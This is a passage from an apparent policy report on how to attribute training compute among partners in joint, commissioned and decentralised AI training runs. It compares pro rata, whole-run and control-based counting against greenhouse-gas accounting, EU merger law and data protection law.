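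6 × (530 × 10⁹) × (270 × 10⁹) ≈ 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP

This is a little over twice the figure for BLOOM. Microsoft owns large data centres, but the training ran on Selene, a supercomputer belonging to NVIDIA. Dividing the compute in proportion to the chips each firm supplied would therefore credit the entire run to NVIDIA, even though both firms put their names on the model. If each had supplied a cluster, the machine records could at least have been used to split the total.

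NVIDIA announced a larger version of this arrangement in March 2026. The Nemotron Coalition brings together several AI companies, including Cursor and the French developer Mistral AI, to build models that anyone can download. NVIDIA and Mistral planned to develop the first model together on NVIDIA's cloud service, and other members were to contribute data, tests and expertise. The whole count is hard to defend with so many contributors, because a company that supplied only test questions could be credited with as much compute as the two firms that trained the model. Whoever uses the whole count would have to decide how much a member must contribute to be considered a partner in the run.

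### Training a model for a client

A company can also commission a model from another developer. The client decides what it needs the model for, and the developer does most or all of the training. Both have a stake in the resulting model, but they don't necessarily share the work as SpaceXAI and Cursor did. For example, when OpenAI and Amazon announced a partnership in February 2026, they said they would develop customised models for Amazon's customer-facing products.

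The amount of compute to assign depends on whether "customised" means a new model or a modest amount of fine-tuning on an existing OpenAI model, which would add far fewer operations. Who it might be assigned to depends on whether Amazon receives the weights or only access to a model that OpenAI continues to hold. A client with its own copy could alter the model itself instead of depending on the developer for any change.

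The partnership also included a large investment by Amazon in OpenAI and a commitment by OpenAI to use more of Amazon's computing, including its Trainium chips. Amazon is therefore OpenAI's client, shareholder and cloud supplier. Only the client relationship involves a model made for Amazon, so treating all of OpenAI's training on Amazon's chips as joint would greatly overstate Amazon's part in it.

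### Cloud rental and investment

A workable definition counts a company as a partner in a joint training run if it helps decide how the training is done, contributes data or staff, or receives rights in the resulting model. Selling computing capacity is not enough. Every cloud company supplies the chips for its customers' training, so a definition that included all suppliers would cover most of the industry.

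SpaceX's own business shows the difference. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and that either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's prospectus, which describes the arrangement as "Cloud Services Agreements" covering both Colossus and Colossus II. These terms give SpaceX a fee, but no role in training Claude and no share in the model. If Anthropic trains a model with this compute, all four rules attribute the compute to Anthropic because it is the only developer.

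Cursor used xAI's machines for a joint run, and Anthropic used them as a tenant within months of that. Chip records might look much alike in both cases, since they show how many chips ran and for how long. To tell the two apart, an operator would need the contract, or at least answers about who directs the training and who gets the weights. It may also need to ask again later, because the arrangement can change. If the report that xAI planned to rent chips to Cursor was correct, their relationship went from ordinary rental to joint training within weeks.

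An investment is further removed from the training. In November 2025 NVIDIA agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which also buys computing that runs on NVIDIA's chips. The money may help to pay for training, but a shareholder doesn't fund a particular run as GENCI did for BLOOM. Attributing compute to shareholders would spread each model across dozens of funds and companies that know nothing about how it was trained. Attribution is harder when an investment comes with something more, such as Microsoft's rights to use OpenAI's models. It is also harder when reports disagree about what a payment is for. In the Cursor deal, Engadget described the $10 billion alternative as an investment in Cursor, while Bloomberg described it as payment for the companies' work together. A payment for joint work is direct evidence of a joint run, whereas an investment alone would have been little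 evidence either way.

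## Should each partner count the whole run or only its share?

Suppose three organisations train a model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and each does enough to qualify as a partner. A has a 50% share of the run, B has 30% and C has 20%. All three are customers of a cloud operator that applies its strictest checks to any customer credited with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Under a pro rata count, the operator credits them as follows:

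A: 0.5 × (1.5 × 10²⁶) = 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

B: 0.3 × (1.5 × 10²⁶) = 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

C: 0.2 × (1.5 × 10²⁶) = 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If each partner counts only its share, the figures add up to the true total, but none reaches the threshold, so no partner faces the strictest checks. When each partner counts the whole run, the operator credits each of the three with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and all of them exceed the threshold. The operator's records then total 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times what the chips performed.

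### How extra partners raise the threshold

The pro rata result holds for any number of partners. Let R be the compute of the run, T the party threshold and n the number of equal partners. Each partner gets credit for R/n, and exceeds the threshold only if

R/n > T, which means R > nT

A pro rata count therefore raises the effective threshold from T to nT. Three equal partners could use up to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and ten could use up to 10²⁷, before any of them faced the strictest checks.

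If the shares are unequal, the partner with the largest share, s, crosses the threshold first, once R > T/s. In the example, s is one half, so the effective threshold for the whole run is 2 × 10²⁶ rather than 3 × 10²⁶. Equal shares allow the largest run before any partner crosses the threshold, so partners who wanted to avoid the checks would divide the run evenly.

The damage is smaller if the operator adds up the compute from several runs. If the same partners repeated their run, A would cross the threshold on the second run, B on the third and C on the fourth. But no partner would face the strictest checks for the first model, and a group that changed its members each time could delay those checks further.

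Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine four techniques that could keep a capable model under a compute threshold, such as building on an existing model instead of starting from scratch. They recommend that regulators account for a reduction in compute of up to about tenfold from such reuse. Counting only each partner's share would give ten equal partners the same tenfold reduction without any change to the training, but the four techniques do not include dividing a run among partners.

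The EU's figure of 10²³ FLOP is a model threshold, so splitting the compute among partners does not affect it. If lawmakers used the same figure as a party threshold with a pro rata count, BLOOM's treatment would depend on the formula and the number of partners. The short formula gives BLOOM about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, so four equal partners would each get credit for about 9.7 × 10²² FLOP, just below the threshold. With the fine-tuning that produced BLOOMZ, each quarter would come to just over 10²³. The hardware formula gives a higher total, 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and seven equal partners would have to share it before each fell below the threshold.

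### What is a share?

The example did not specify what its percentages measured. Suppose A paid half the costs, B owns the larger cluster, and C is a university whose researchers did most of the work. The three jointly own the company that holds the model. The table shows four ways to divide the 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, using invented but plausible numbers.

| Measure | A | B | C | Above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
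| Money | 50%: 7.5 × 10²⁵ | 30%: 4.5 × 10²⁵ | 20%: 3.0 × 10²⁵ | Nobody |
| GPU hours | 20%: 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 70%: 1.05 × 10²⁶ | 10%: 1.5 × 10²⁵ | B |
| Equity in the joint company | 40%: 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 40%: 6.0 × 10²⁵ | 20%: 3.0 × 10²⁵ | Nobody |
| Staff time | 15%: 2.25 × 10²⁵ | 15%: 2.25 × 10²⁵ | 70%: 1.05 × 10²⁶ | C |

Even the choice between GPU hours and FLOP can change a partner's share. If two partners supply equal numbers of GPU hours, one on A100s and the other on H100s, counting by hours credits each with half the run, or 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But the H100 is about three times as fast, so at equal utilisation the partner using H100s performs 76% of the operations, or 1.14 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which exceeds the threshold.

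Since the threshold is in FLOP, the most natural measure of each partner's share is the number of operations its chips perform. But if A pays for time on B's cluster, the rule has to specify which of them supplied the operations. Counting operations also ignores the researchers' work, but a split by staff time would credit a university with FLOP it never supplied. A regulator that wants a pro rata count has to choose the measure before training starts. Otherwise the partners can pick whichever split keeps them all below the threshold.

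### The burden of a whole count

Counting the whole run for each partner avoids the need to work out shares. It also makes sense because a model can't be divided. If C keeps a copy of the weights, it has a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, whatever fraction of the cost it paid. Adding partners doesn't help anyone avoid the checks either, because the whole run counts for every partner.

The rule is much harder to defend for minor contributors. Suppose a public supercomputing centre supplies 1% of the compute for ten runs of this size and qualifies as a partner in each. It has supplied 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, but if each run counts in full, it is credited with 1.5 × 10²⁷, fifteen times the threshold. A public body like GENCI might hesitate to make its next grant if the last one subjected it to the same checks as a large AI company. A university might keep its researchers out of a joint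 project to protect its other work on the same cloud.

The inflated totals are a smaller problem because an operator can give each run an identifier and count it only once when adding up compute across customers, while still showing the full figure on each partner's record. Correct totals would not remove the burden on universities and donors.

### Minimum contributions and joint filings

One way to spare small partners is to set a minimum contribution. With a minimum of 25%, A and B would count the whole run and C would count nothing. But if five partners contributed 20% each, none would count the run, however large it was. This is worse than a pro rata count, under which all five would cross the threshold once the run exceeded 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

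A minimum in FLOP works better than a minimum percentage. If every partner that supplies at least 10²⁵ FLOP must count the whole run, a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have to be split equally among 16 partners before none of them had to count all of it. Under the pro rata count, two partners are enough. A minimum in FLOP also accounts for the fact that a small percentage of a huge run can matter more than half of a modest one.

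Greenhouse-gas accounting offers a precedent. When GHG Protocol revised its rules for company emissions, it removed a minimum ownership stake for reporting so that companies could report emissions from smaller holdings when they were significant. Neither kind of minimum accounts for labour. A university that contributed only researchers would have supplied no FLOP, however important those researchers were to the run, so a regulator would need a separate test for it.

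The partners could also submit a single filing for the whole group. The EU Merger Regulation (reproduced in European Commission, 2004) requires companies that acquire joint control of a business to notify the deal jointly. The Commission can revoke a decision based on incorrect information for which one of the companies is responsible, so each has a reason to check what the others submit.

If A filed for B and C as well, the regulator would receive the correct total once and the university would have less paperwork. But the filing wouldn't show whether C belongs in the cloud operator's strictest tier, so the operator would still need a rule for assigning the compute. B and C should remain responsible for the filing's accuracy. If only the filer were responsible, the partners would have an incentive to nominate whichever of them had the least to lose.

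### Treating the partners as one developer

Casper and colleagues treat a formal partnership as one developer. Under this single-developer rule, the operator in the example opens one record for the partnership and enters 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The partnership exceeds the threshold, the total is correct, and nobody has to calculate shares, all of which would still be true if a fourth member joined.

The rule works only if there is a partnership to identify. A footnote leaves crowdsourced and federated projects to later standards. These are harder because thousands of volunteers might lend their computers to a run without signing any agreement with one another. Treating them all as part of the developer would make each volunteer part of a body with legal duties, but if none were included, it would be unclear whose total should count their compute.

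Companies could try to avoid the rule by cooperating informally, but few would put large sums into a run without a contract. In another footnote, Casper and colleagues apply the rule to partners that have contracted to pass an unfinished model to one another through public releases. Their proposal would also require an itemised report that auditors can check. A partnership could use it to list what each member supplied, even though the total appears only once.

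The single-developer rule also has a weakness when a party threshold covers several runs. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and A trains five models of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, each with a different partner, supplying half the compute for each. Every partnership stays below the threshold, but A would exceed it under either a pro rata count (2.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP) or a whole count (4.5 × 10²⁶). To catch this, the operator has to link each partnership to its members, and then still has to choose between the two counts when adding the partnership's compute to each member's record.

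### Who answers for the partnership?

Someone must also be able to carry out the partnership's duties. If the partners have set up a joint company, a regulator can send it an order or a fine. BigScience apparently had no legal personality, so a regulator would have had to identify the participants behind it. Casper and colleagues don't specify who would be responsible in such a case.

One option is joint and several liability, under which a regulator can demand full compliance from any partner. This encourages the partners to supervise one another, but it exposes a university with a small part in the run to all the duties, much as counting the whole run for each partner does. A lighter option is to make the partners name a responsible organisation before training starts.

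The law would then need a default in case the partners named nobody to take on the duties. If the default were the largest supplier of compute, the duties for BLOOM would have gone to GENCI, although Hugging Face would have been a better choice. The default could instead be the party that controls the weights, but for BLOOM that would have led back to BigScience.

### How companies divide greenhouse-gas emissions

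Accountants have had to divide the emissions of joint ventures for more than twenty years. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a standard for company emissions accounts, lets a company choose between two approaches (2004 edition, quoted in GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions*, 2025). Under the equity-share approach, a company reports emissions in proportion to its stake in the business. Under the control approach, it reports all the emissions from operations it controls and none from other operations.

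A company that chooses the control approach must also choose between two tests. Financial control means the power to direct a business's financial and operating policies for economic gain. Operational control means full authority to introduce and carry out its operating policies. *Determine Organizational Boundaries*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, shows that partners in a joint venture report their equity shares even under the financial test.

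Suppose A, B and C own 50%, 30% and 20% of a factory, control its finances jointly and leave A to run it. The factory emits 150,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year. Under both the equity-share and financial-control approaches, A reports 75,000 tonnes, B reports 45,000 and C reports 30,000. Under operational control, A reports all 150,000 and the others report none.

The percentage of a joint venture's emissions that a company reports depends on the accounting method, even when everyone agrees who owns what. *Setting Organizational Boundaries*, from the EPA's earlier voluntary programme Climate Leaders, gives the example of Holland Industries, a chemicals group that owns 83% of a subsidiary, which in turn owns half of a joint venture. Holland Industries would report 41.5% of the venture's emissions by equity share (83% of 50%), 50% by financial control and none by operational control.

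Emissions can also go unreported under the operational control approach, because none of the partners reports a joint venture's emissions if the venture sets its own operating policies. In the same way, the compute of a research collaboration that directed its own training could go uncounted by every partner.

When partners choose different approaches, they may count the same emissions twice. Climate Leaders considered this acceptable in voluntary reports, provided that companies disclosed their method. Double counting would matter more for a legal threshold. If A counted the whole training run because it controlled it, while B and C counted their shares, the recorded total would be 2.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If A counted only its half, while B and C used the control approach and counted nothing, the total would be 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which omits half the run. A compute rule would therefore have to require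 all partners to use the same method.

The equity share follows the profits and risks, so it is useful to an investor who wants to know what a company might have to pay for. Climate Leaders doesn't recommend one approach over the other, but suggests that control seems more appropriate for tracking performance, because managers can be held accountable only for activities they control. It adds that equity-share accounts can cost more to prepare, since a company may struggle to get data from a business that someone else runs. A minor partner without access to the training records would have the same difficulty with a pro rata count.

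The Protocol is moving away from equity shares as a main approach. Its 2025 draft would require companies to report on the basis of control and recommends financial control. Only 2% of companies that publicly disclosed their emissions in 2023 to CDP, an organisation that collects environmental data, used the equity share. A company with a stake in a venture that it doesn't financially control would still report its percentage of the venture's emissions, but under "scope 3", a separate category for indirect emissions such as those from investments.

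This revision is not yet in force. In July 2026, the Protocol's staff confirmed that the current standard still allows all three methods and explained that the proposal would keep operational control as an independent option (GHG Protocol, *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes*, 2026). Later that month, GHG Protocol (2026) announced a joint standard with the International Organization for Standardization, which it plans to publish in the last quarter of 2028.

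At the July meeting, one member of the working group warned that companies might reduce the emissions in their main accounts by leasing equipment instead of owning it, although the equipment would emit just as much. Partners in a joint run could likewise reduce their shares of the compute by leasing chips if those shares depended on ownership.

But the risk from a model can't be divided among partners the way emissions can. A factory that halves its emissions does roughly half the damage to the climate, so it makes sense to put half the tonnes in a partner's accounts. Half the compute behind a model doesn't correspond to half its capabilities or half its risk. Emissions accounts also include each partner's figure whatever its size, whereas a partner just below a compute threshold may face no extra checks. The equity share is therefore a poor way to decide which partners need checking, though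 it works well for recording what each one supplied.

### How EU merger law divides turnover

EU merger law is closer to a party threshold, because it applies based on the size of the companies in a deal. One of its tests requires, among other conditions, that at least two of them each have EU-wide turnover, or sales, above €100 million. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) still cites Article 5 of the Merger Regulation as the rule for calculating turnover.

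When companies in a deal jointly control another business, Article 5 divides that business's sales to outsiders equally among them, so nobody has to decide whether to measure their shares by money, equity or labour. Sales between the business and its owners don't count. If A, B and C jointly control a business with €300 million of outside sales, each adds €100 million to its own turnover, even if dividing the sales by stake would give them €150 million, €90 million and €60 million.

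Equal division credits each partner with 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Whatever the partners contributed, the run would have to reach nT, or 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, before any of them met the threshold, compared with 2 × 10²⁶ under a split by actual shares. Token partners worsen this distortion. If A supplied 98% of the run and two others supplied 1% each, a count by contribution would put A at 1.47 × 10²⁶ FLOP, above the threshold, but equal division would still credit A with only a third of the run. Merger law limits this problem by dividing turnover only among companies that share control, so a small investor without control rights doesn't reduce anyone else's figure.

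Merger law also has safeguards that a compute rule could borrow. Article 5 adds together the turnover of a company, its parents and its subsidiaries, so a firm can't make itself look smaller by splitting its business among companies it owns. The same rule for compute would stop A from dividing a run among its own subsidiaries, though it wouldn't help with independent partners. Article 5 also treats certain deals between the same parties within two years as one. The Global Legal Post's *European Union* explains that this prevents the parties from avoiding review by splitting a transaction.

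EU authorities sometimes assess the parents of a joint venture instead of the joint venture itself. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Jurisdictional Issues in Deals Involving Joint Ventures* (2020) describes a case in which the cement companies HeidelbergCement and Schwenk planned an acquisition through their joint venture, DDC. The EU's General Court found that the two parents were the real players and that the Commission was right to consider each parent's own turnover. Similarly, if a new joint company with no history of using compute applied for an account, a cloud operator could check the organisations behind it.

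The comparison has limits because turnover serves a different purpose in merger law. Noerr's *Turnover calculation of joint ventures in EU merger control* explains that turnover reflects the companies' economic significance and resources, and determines which competition authority should review a deal. A deal with a low figure may therefore go to a national authority instead of the Commission. In the cloud example, a low figure removes the strictest checks, and there may be no other authority to take over. Rough equal shares are easier to accept when a mistake mainly changes who carries out the review. A joint venture's sales also often add little to its owners' existing turnover, while a joint run may be the largest a partner has ever trained.

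## Should the party that controls the weights count the whole run?

The control rule assigns all of a run's compute to the party that controls the weights. The argument for it is that this party can test the finished model, protect the files from theft and decide whether to release it, and these are most of the duties that follow from a compute threshold. A partner that only paid for chip time can't test the model unless someone gives it access.

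The rule also keeps the arithmetic simple. If A alone controls the model that A, B and C trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the cloud operator credits A with the full amount. This neither raises the effective threshold, as a pro rata count does, nor burdens minor contributors, as a whole count does.

All of this assumes that one party controls the weights. Greenhouse-gas accounting can often assume a single controller because a factory is in one place and has an operator, but weights are files, and several parties can hold copies at once.

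### Five meanings of control

"Control" of the weights can mean possessing a copy, deciding on release, being able to retrain the model, having a veto, or holding a licence to the technology. A contract can give these to different partners. Suppose in the example that B's data centre stores the only copy, while A decides whether to release the model. C's researchers wrote the training code, and only they know how to train the model further. C can also block a release on ethical grounds. A and B both have licences to build products on the model.

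| Meaning of control | What it allows | Who has it | Compute assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession of a copy | Running, copying or altering the model | B | 1.5 × 10²⁶ to B |
| Decision on release | Offering the model to others or withholding it | A | 1.5 × 10²⁶ to A |
| Ability to retrain | Changing what the model can do | B and C, but only together | No obvious answer |
| Veto | Blocking a release | C | 1.5 × 10²⁶ to C |
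| Licence | Using the model or its technology lawfully | A and B | 1.5 × 10²⁶ to each |

Every row describes the same run, but the strictest checks could fall on any of the three partners, or on two at once. In the last row, the records total 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twice what the chips performed, because a licence can have several holders and each counts the whole run.

Possession matters most for preventing theft. But a cloud company that stores a customer's weights may have no right to use them, and a rule based on possession would credit it with the compute of every model on its disks. The ability to retrain matters because, as Casper and colleagues point out, modest further development of a highly capable model can substantially change its capabilities. But retraining takes weights, code, chips and skilled people, and no partner in the example has all four. A veto lets C stop a release but not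 carry out a test. A licence is a legal right of little practical use until someone provides the files or access to the model.

The release decision fits the control rule best. The party that decides on release can insist on tests and withhold the model if the results are bad, even if it has to ask B for access. Every party with a usable copy should have a separate duty to protect it from theft, whichever party counts the compute.

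### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models

OpenAI develops its own models, but Microsoft has much broader rights to them than an ordinary customer does. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026), the partnership began in June 2019 with a $1 billion investment from Microsoft, which later served for a time as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider.

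OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft's rights to its models and products would run through 2032 and would cover models that came after artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods behind its models, would last through 2030 or until an independent panel of experts verified that OpenAI had achieved AGI, whichever came first.

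This research category excludes the weights, the architecture, and the code for running and fine-tuning the models. Microsoft keeps its rights to all of these, so it is allowed to use most of what it would need to run and alter an OpenAI model. However, OpenAI counts models intended only for research or internal use as research. If OpenAI trained a very large model and never released it, Microsoft's rights to that model could end years before its rights to OpenAI's products.

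The October agreement also contained compute thresholds. It allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other companies, but if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI had declared AGI, the resulting models would be subject to the thresholds. OpenAI published no figure for the thresholds and described them only as "significantly larger than the size of systems used to train leading models today". That phrase could refer to a total in FLOP or to the size of a computing cluster.

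An earlier version of the deal was stricter. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that it barred Microsoft from doing its own AGI research and capped the size of the models it could train. They give the cap in operations per second, which is a speed, but also describe it as an approximation of the total computing power used in training. It is unclear which of the two the companies had agreed to limit.

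These clauses show that a licence and a copy of the weights don't guarantee the freedom to retrain. Microsoft might have the files, the code and enough chips, and still have to stop at a limit it had agreed with OpenAI. The companies also haven't published how they would count a model that Microsoft built on OpenAI's weights, which already took a great deal of compute to train.

The terms changed again on 27 April 2026. SiliconANGLE counts this as at least the third revision since the start of 2025. OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) both state that Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products lasts through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can now offer all its products through any cloud company. It will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. Verdict's *Microsoft, OpenAI revise partnership to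 end exclusive AI model rights* reports that the amendment removed a clause that would have let OpenAI stop these payments once it reached AGI.

In April, neither company mentioned the compute thresholds or the panel that was to verify AGI. The thresholds may still apply, but the October wording ties them to a declaration of AGI, and the companies have changed their definition of AGI before. Willison quotes a report that, under an earlier agreement, AGI counted as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could earn its first investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion. A regulator that relied on the October statement alone could be applying terms the companies have since dropped.

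Control of an OpenAI model is therefore shared, though not equally. OpenAI decides on release, but the October agreement allowed it to publish the weights only of models that met certain capability criteria, and didn't specify who sets those criteria. Microsoft has the licence and very probably copies of at least some of the weights, since its rights to the code would be of little use without them. Neither company has announced that Microsoft can veto a release. Microsoft's influence as a shareholder has also shrunk. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) puts its stake at 24% in September 2026, down from about 27% after the restructuring of October 2025. According to TechCrunch, Microsoft gave up its control over OpenAI in that restructuring.

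OpenAI counts all the compute if control means deciding whether to release the model, and Microsoft counts it too if control means having the weights or a licence to them. OpenAI could now give a third company the same licence, and a rule based on licences would then credit that company with the compute of models it did not help train. When Microsoft's licence expired, the same rule would remove the compute from Microsoft's record, even if its engineers had worked with the models for years.

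Microsoft's access still matters for safety, because a company with the weights and the fine-tuning code may be able to remove a model's safeguards without OpenAI's help. A regulator could require Microsoft to protect its copies and test its own modified versions without counting the original training compute as Microsoft's.

### Who controls a decentralised run?

Microsoft and OpenAI are two known companies with a contract. In decentralised training, many people or firms in different places lend chips and connect them over the internet. INTELLECT-1 (2024) and Covenant-72B (2026) are two such runs with detailed technical reports.

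Ordinary training requires the chips to exchange data at every step, which is too slow over the internet. Both runs used methods that let participants work alone for longer. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe each round as follows. Every participant starts with the same weights, θ, and trains its own copy on its own part of the data for 30 steps. Participant r then has slightly different weights, θᵣ, and calculates the difference:

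Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ

It compresses this difference to less than a hundredth of its original size and uploads it. The participants download one another's differences, average them and use the average to update the shared weights. Leaving out the compression, the update is:

θ(new) = θ − α × (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_R) / R

Here R is the number of contributions used in the round, and α sets the size of the update. Every participant finishes the round with the same complete model and starts the next round from it.

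INTELLECT-1 used a related method. Its nodes, each a group of eight chips, trained independently for about 38 minutes between exchanges (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*). A node that joined partway through downloaded the current model from another participant.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 30 approved sponsors, with up to 14 nodes running at once | Anyone who could supply at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips |
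| Parameters and tokens | 10 billion; 1 trillion | 72 billion; about 1.1 trillion |
| Compute by the short formula | 6.0 × 10²² FLOP | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Coordinator | Prime Intellect | Covenant AI |
| Copies during training | Every active node | Every active participant |
| Release | Public, including intermediate versions | Public, including intermediate versions |

If control means possession, every contributor to these runs had it before the model was even finished. The control rule then gives the same result as a whole count. A sponsor that lent INTELLECT-1 one node of eight H100s for a week, at about 40% utilisation, would have supplied roughly:

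8 × 604,800 seconds × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 ≈ 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is about 3% of the run, but the rule would credit the sponsor with all 6 × 10²² FLOP. Once the model was public, anyone who downloaded it would have the same claim to possession as the sponsor.

The coordinators had more influence than the contributors. Covenant AI's team chose the architecture and prepared the data, and the system assigned each participant a portion of the data. When fewer people took part than expected, the team extended the training schedule. When progress stalled late in the run, it reduced α from 1 to 0.65. The team also did the final fine-tuning separately. Contributors could leave, which affected the schedule, but Lidin and colleagues describe no vote on these decisions.

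A program called a validator determined whose work entered the model. It checked whether each participant's update improved the model's predictions. To catch people who copied others' work, it gave a negative score to any update that helped more with random data than with the data assigned to that participant. The system also kept slightly more participants active in each round than it needed, to replace any who dropped out. Some chips therefore did work that the shared model never used, and a pro rata count based on machine records would include that work.

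Such a count might not be possible anyway, since some contributors may be anonymous. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier run, of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, that used the same validator system. Anyone with an internet connection could join without approval or identification, and the system paid participants in digital tokens according to how useful their updates were. The payment records show which accounts earned tokens, but not necessarily who owns those accounts.

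In both runs, the coordinator is the best candidate to be attributed the compute, because it directed the training and published the model. But it had little control over the weights. Neither Prime Intellect nor Covenant AI could have kept them secret while other people had complete copies on their machines. If a test halfway through had revealed a danger, Covenant AI could have stopped coordinating the run, but it couldn't have forced the participants to delete their copies. To meet a duty to secure or withhold the model, either coordinator would have had to train it differently.

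A future run might not have a coordinator like this. If volunteers jointly maintained the software and voted on each change, or if the system split the weights so that no participant held a complete set, the control rule might leave nobody responsible for counting the compute. Lawmakers would have to decide whether that responsibility fell to the people who wrote the software or those who published the final model, and in an anonymous project lawmakers might be unable to find either group.

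Decentralised runs are still small. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of 10²⁵ FLOP and less than 1% of 10²⁶, and INTELLECT-1 stayed below even the EU's 10²³ threshold. But decentralised training has advanced since 2024. That year, Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* warned that a developer could split a run among several data centres and stay below the threshold for customer checks at each. The article noted that nobody knew whether training would work across data centres owned by different companies. INTELLECT-1 soon showed that it could, at least for a small model. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) then reported reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter model across a network open to anyone.

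Covenant-72B came about 15 months after INTELLECT-1 and used eight times as much compute. At that rate of growth, decentralised training would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in early 2028, though two runs are too few for a forecast.

### Moving the weights or giving them away

If all of a run's compute counts toward the party that controls the weights, partners can try to avoid a party threshold by putting each model in a separate shell company, a company with no real business. Three shells might each hold a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. None would reach a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, although the same partners had used 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total.

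Grouping parents with their subsidiaries, as EU merger law does, would cover shells that the partners own, but not a trust or a friendly firm with separate owners. For those, the regulator would have to look at who makes the decisions. A shell with no engineers can't test or retrain a model, and if it releases the model only when one of the partners tells it to, that partner controls the release. Evidence of that control could include a licence back to the partner or the partner's right to buy the shell for a nominal price.

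A genuine sale is a harder case. The buyer can now release or withhold the model, so it should take on the duties that go with the weights. But if the compute also leaves the seller's record, a company could train one large model after another without ever crossing a party threshold, by selling each one before starting the next. The seller would keep its experienced staff and its methods, and possibly a copy of the model. It therefore makes sense to keep the compute on the seller's record even after the duties for that model pass to the buyer. New York law deals with a related case, in which a developer transfers the intellectual property in a model.

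Open release gives everyone a copy of the weights, so the rule should assign the compute to whoever controlled them just before the release, and leave it there. Otherwise a developer could remove compute from its total by publishing its models, and a student who downloaded one would be credited with the entire run.

Casper and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about people who download a model. They would exclude the compute used to create existing open resources, partly because anyone can obtain those capabilities without effort. They suggest an exception for resources the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before it began work on the new model. Without this exception, a developer could publish a half-finished model and leave the first half of the training out of its count.

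Fixing the date determines who counts the compute, but not what that party can still do about the model. After an open release such as BLOOM's, the developer can publish warnings or an improved version but can't recall existing copies. Any duty to test the model or consider withholding it therefore has to apply before the release. Participants in Covenant-72B and INTELLECT-1 received complete copies from the start, so the duty would have to apply before each exchange of weights, which is hardly practical.

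### Duties that begin before training

A cloud operator needs to know who its customer is before training starts, and a plan for handling dangerous capabilities is most useful when written before they appear. At that stage there are no finished weights to control.

The partners could name in their contract the party due to control the finished model, and that party would take on the early duties. But plans change during long runs. SpaceX went from being Cursor's partner to its owner in the months around the release of Grok 4.5, and OpenAI and Microsoft have revised their agreement repeatedly. The partners would need to report any change in who was due to control the weights, and the party originally named should remain responsible until another had accepted the role.

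Someone always holds the current version of the weights, because they exist from the first step of training, when they are little more than random numbers. Developers also save copies along the way, as the BLOOM team did every three hours. A model that is nine-tenths finished may already be nearly as capable as the final one. During the run, however, the most important power is to change or stop the training. The training team normally has this power, even if another company is due to receive the weights.

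A workable version of the control rule would place the early duties on the party that directs the training, then transfer them to the party that decides on release once the model is ready. In many runs, one company does both. When a client commissions a model and receives the weights at the end, the contract should specify when the duties transfer. Only one party at a time should have the run's total compute on its record, or both will count it.

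### Influence in data protection law

Data protection law has long assigned responsibility among organisations that handle the same information. A controller decides why and how to process personal data, while a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. Two organisations that make these decisions together are joint controllers. Having a copy of the data does not by itself determine an organisation's role.

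In August 2024, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), consulted on how these roles apply to generative AI. Its *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain* maintains that whether an organisation is a controller depends on how much control and influence it has in practice over the purposes and means of each activity, and that a contract doesn't necessarily settle the question. A developer's decisions about training data, architecture, safeguards and distribution can largely determine how a model later handles personal data. The ICO therefore considers joint controllership likely when a company deploys another company's closed model.

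In a joint run, this approach would give little weight to a shell company that followed its owner's orders. A data centre that merely stored the weights would look more like a processor than a controller. Most contributors to Covenant-72B would also look more like processors, because they trained on assigned data under rules that others had written, whereas Covenant AI would be a controller. A funder that chose the training data and could block the release might be a joint controller even if it never received a copy of the weights. The approach also assigns responsibility separately for each activity, so OpenAI could be responsible for training a model while Microsoft was responsible for its own fine-tuned version.

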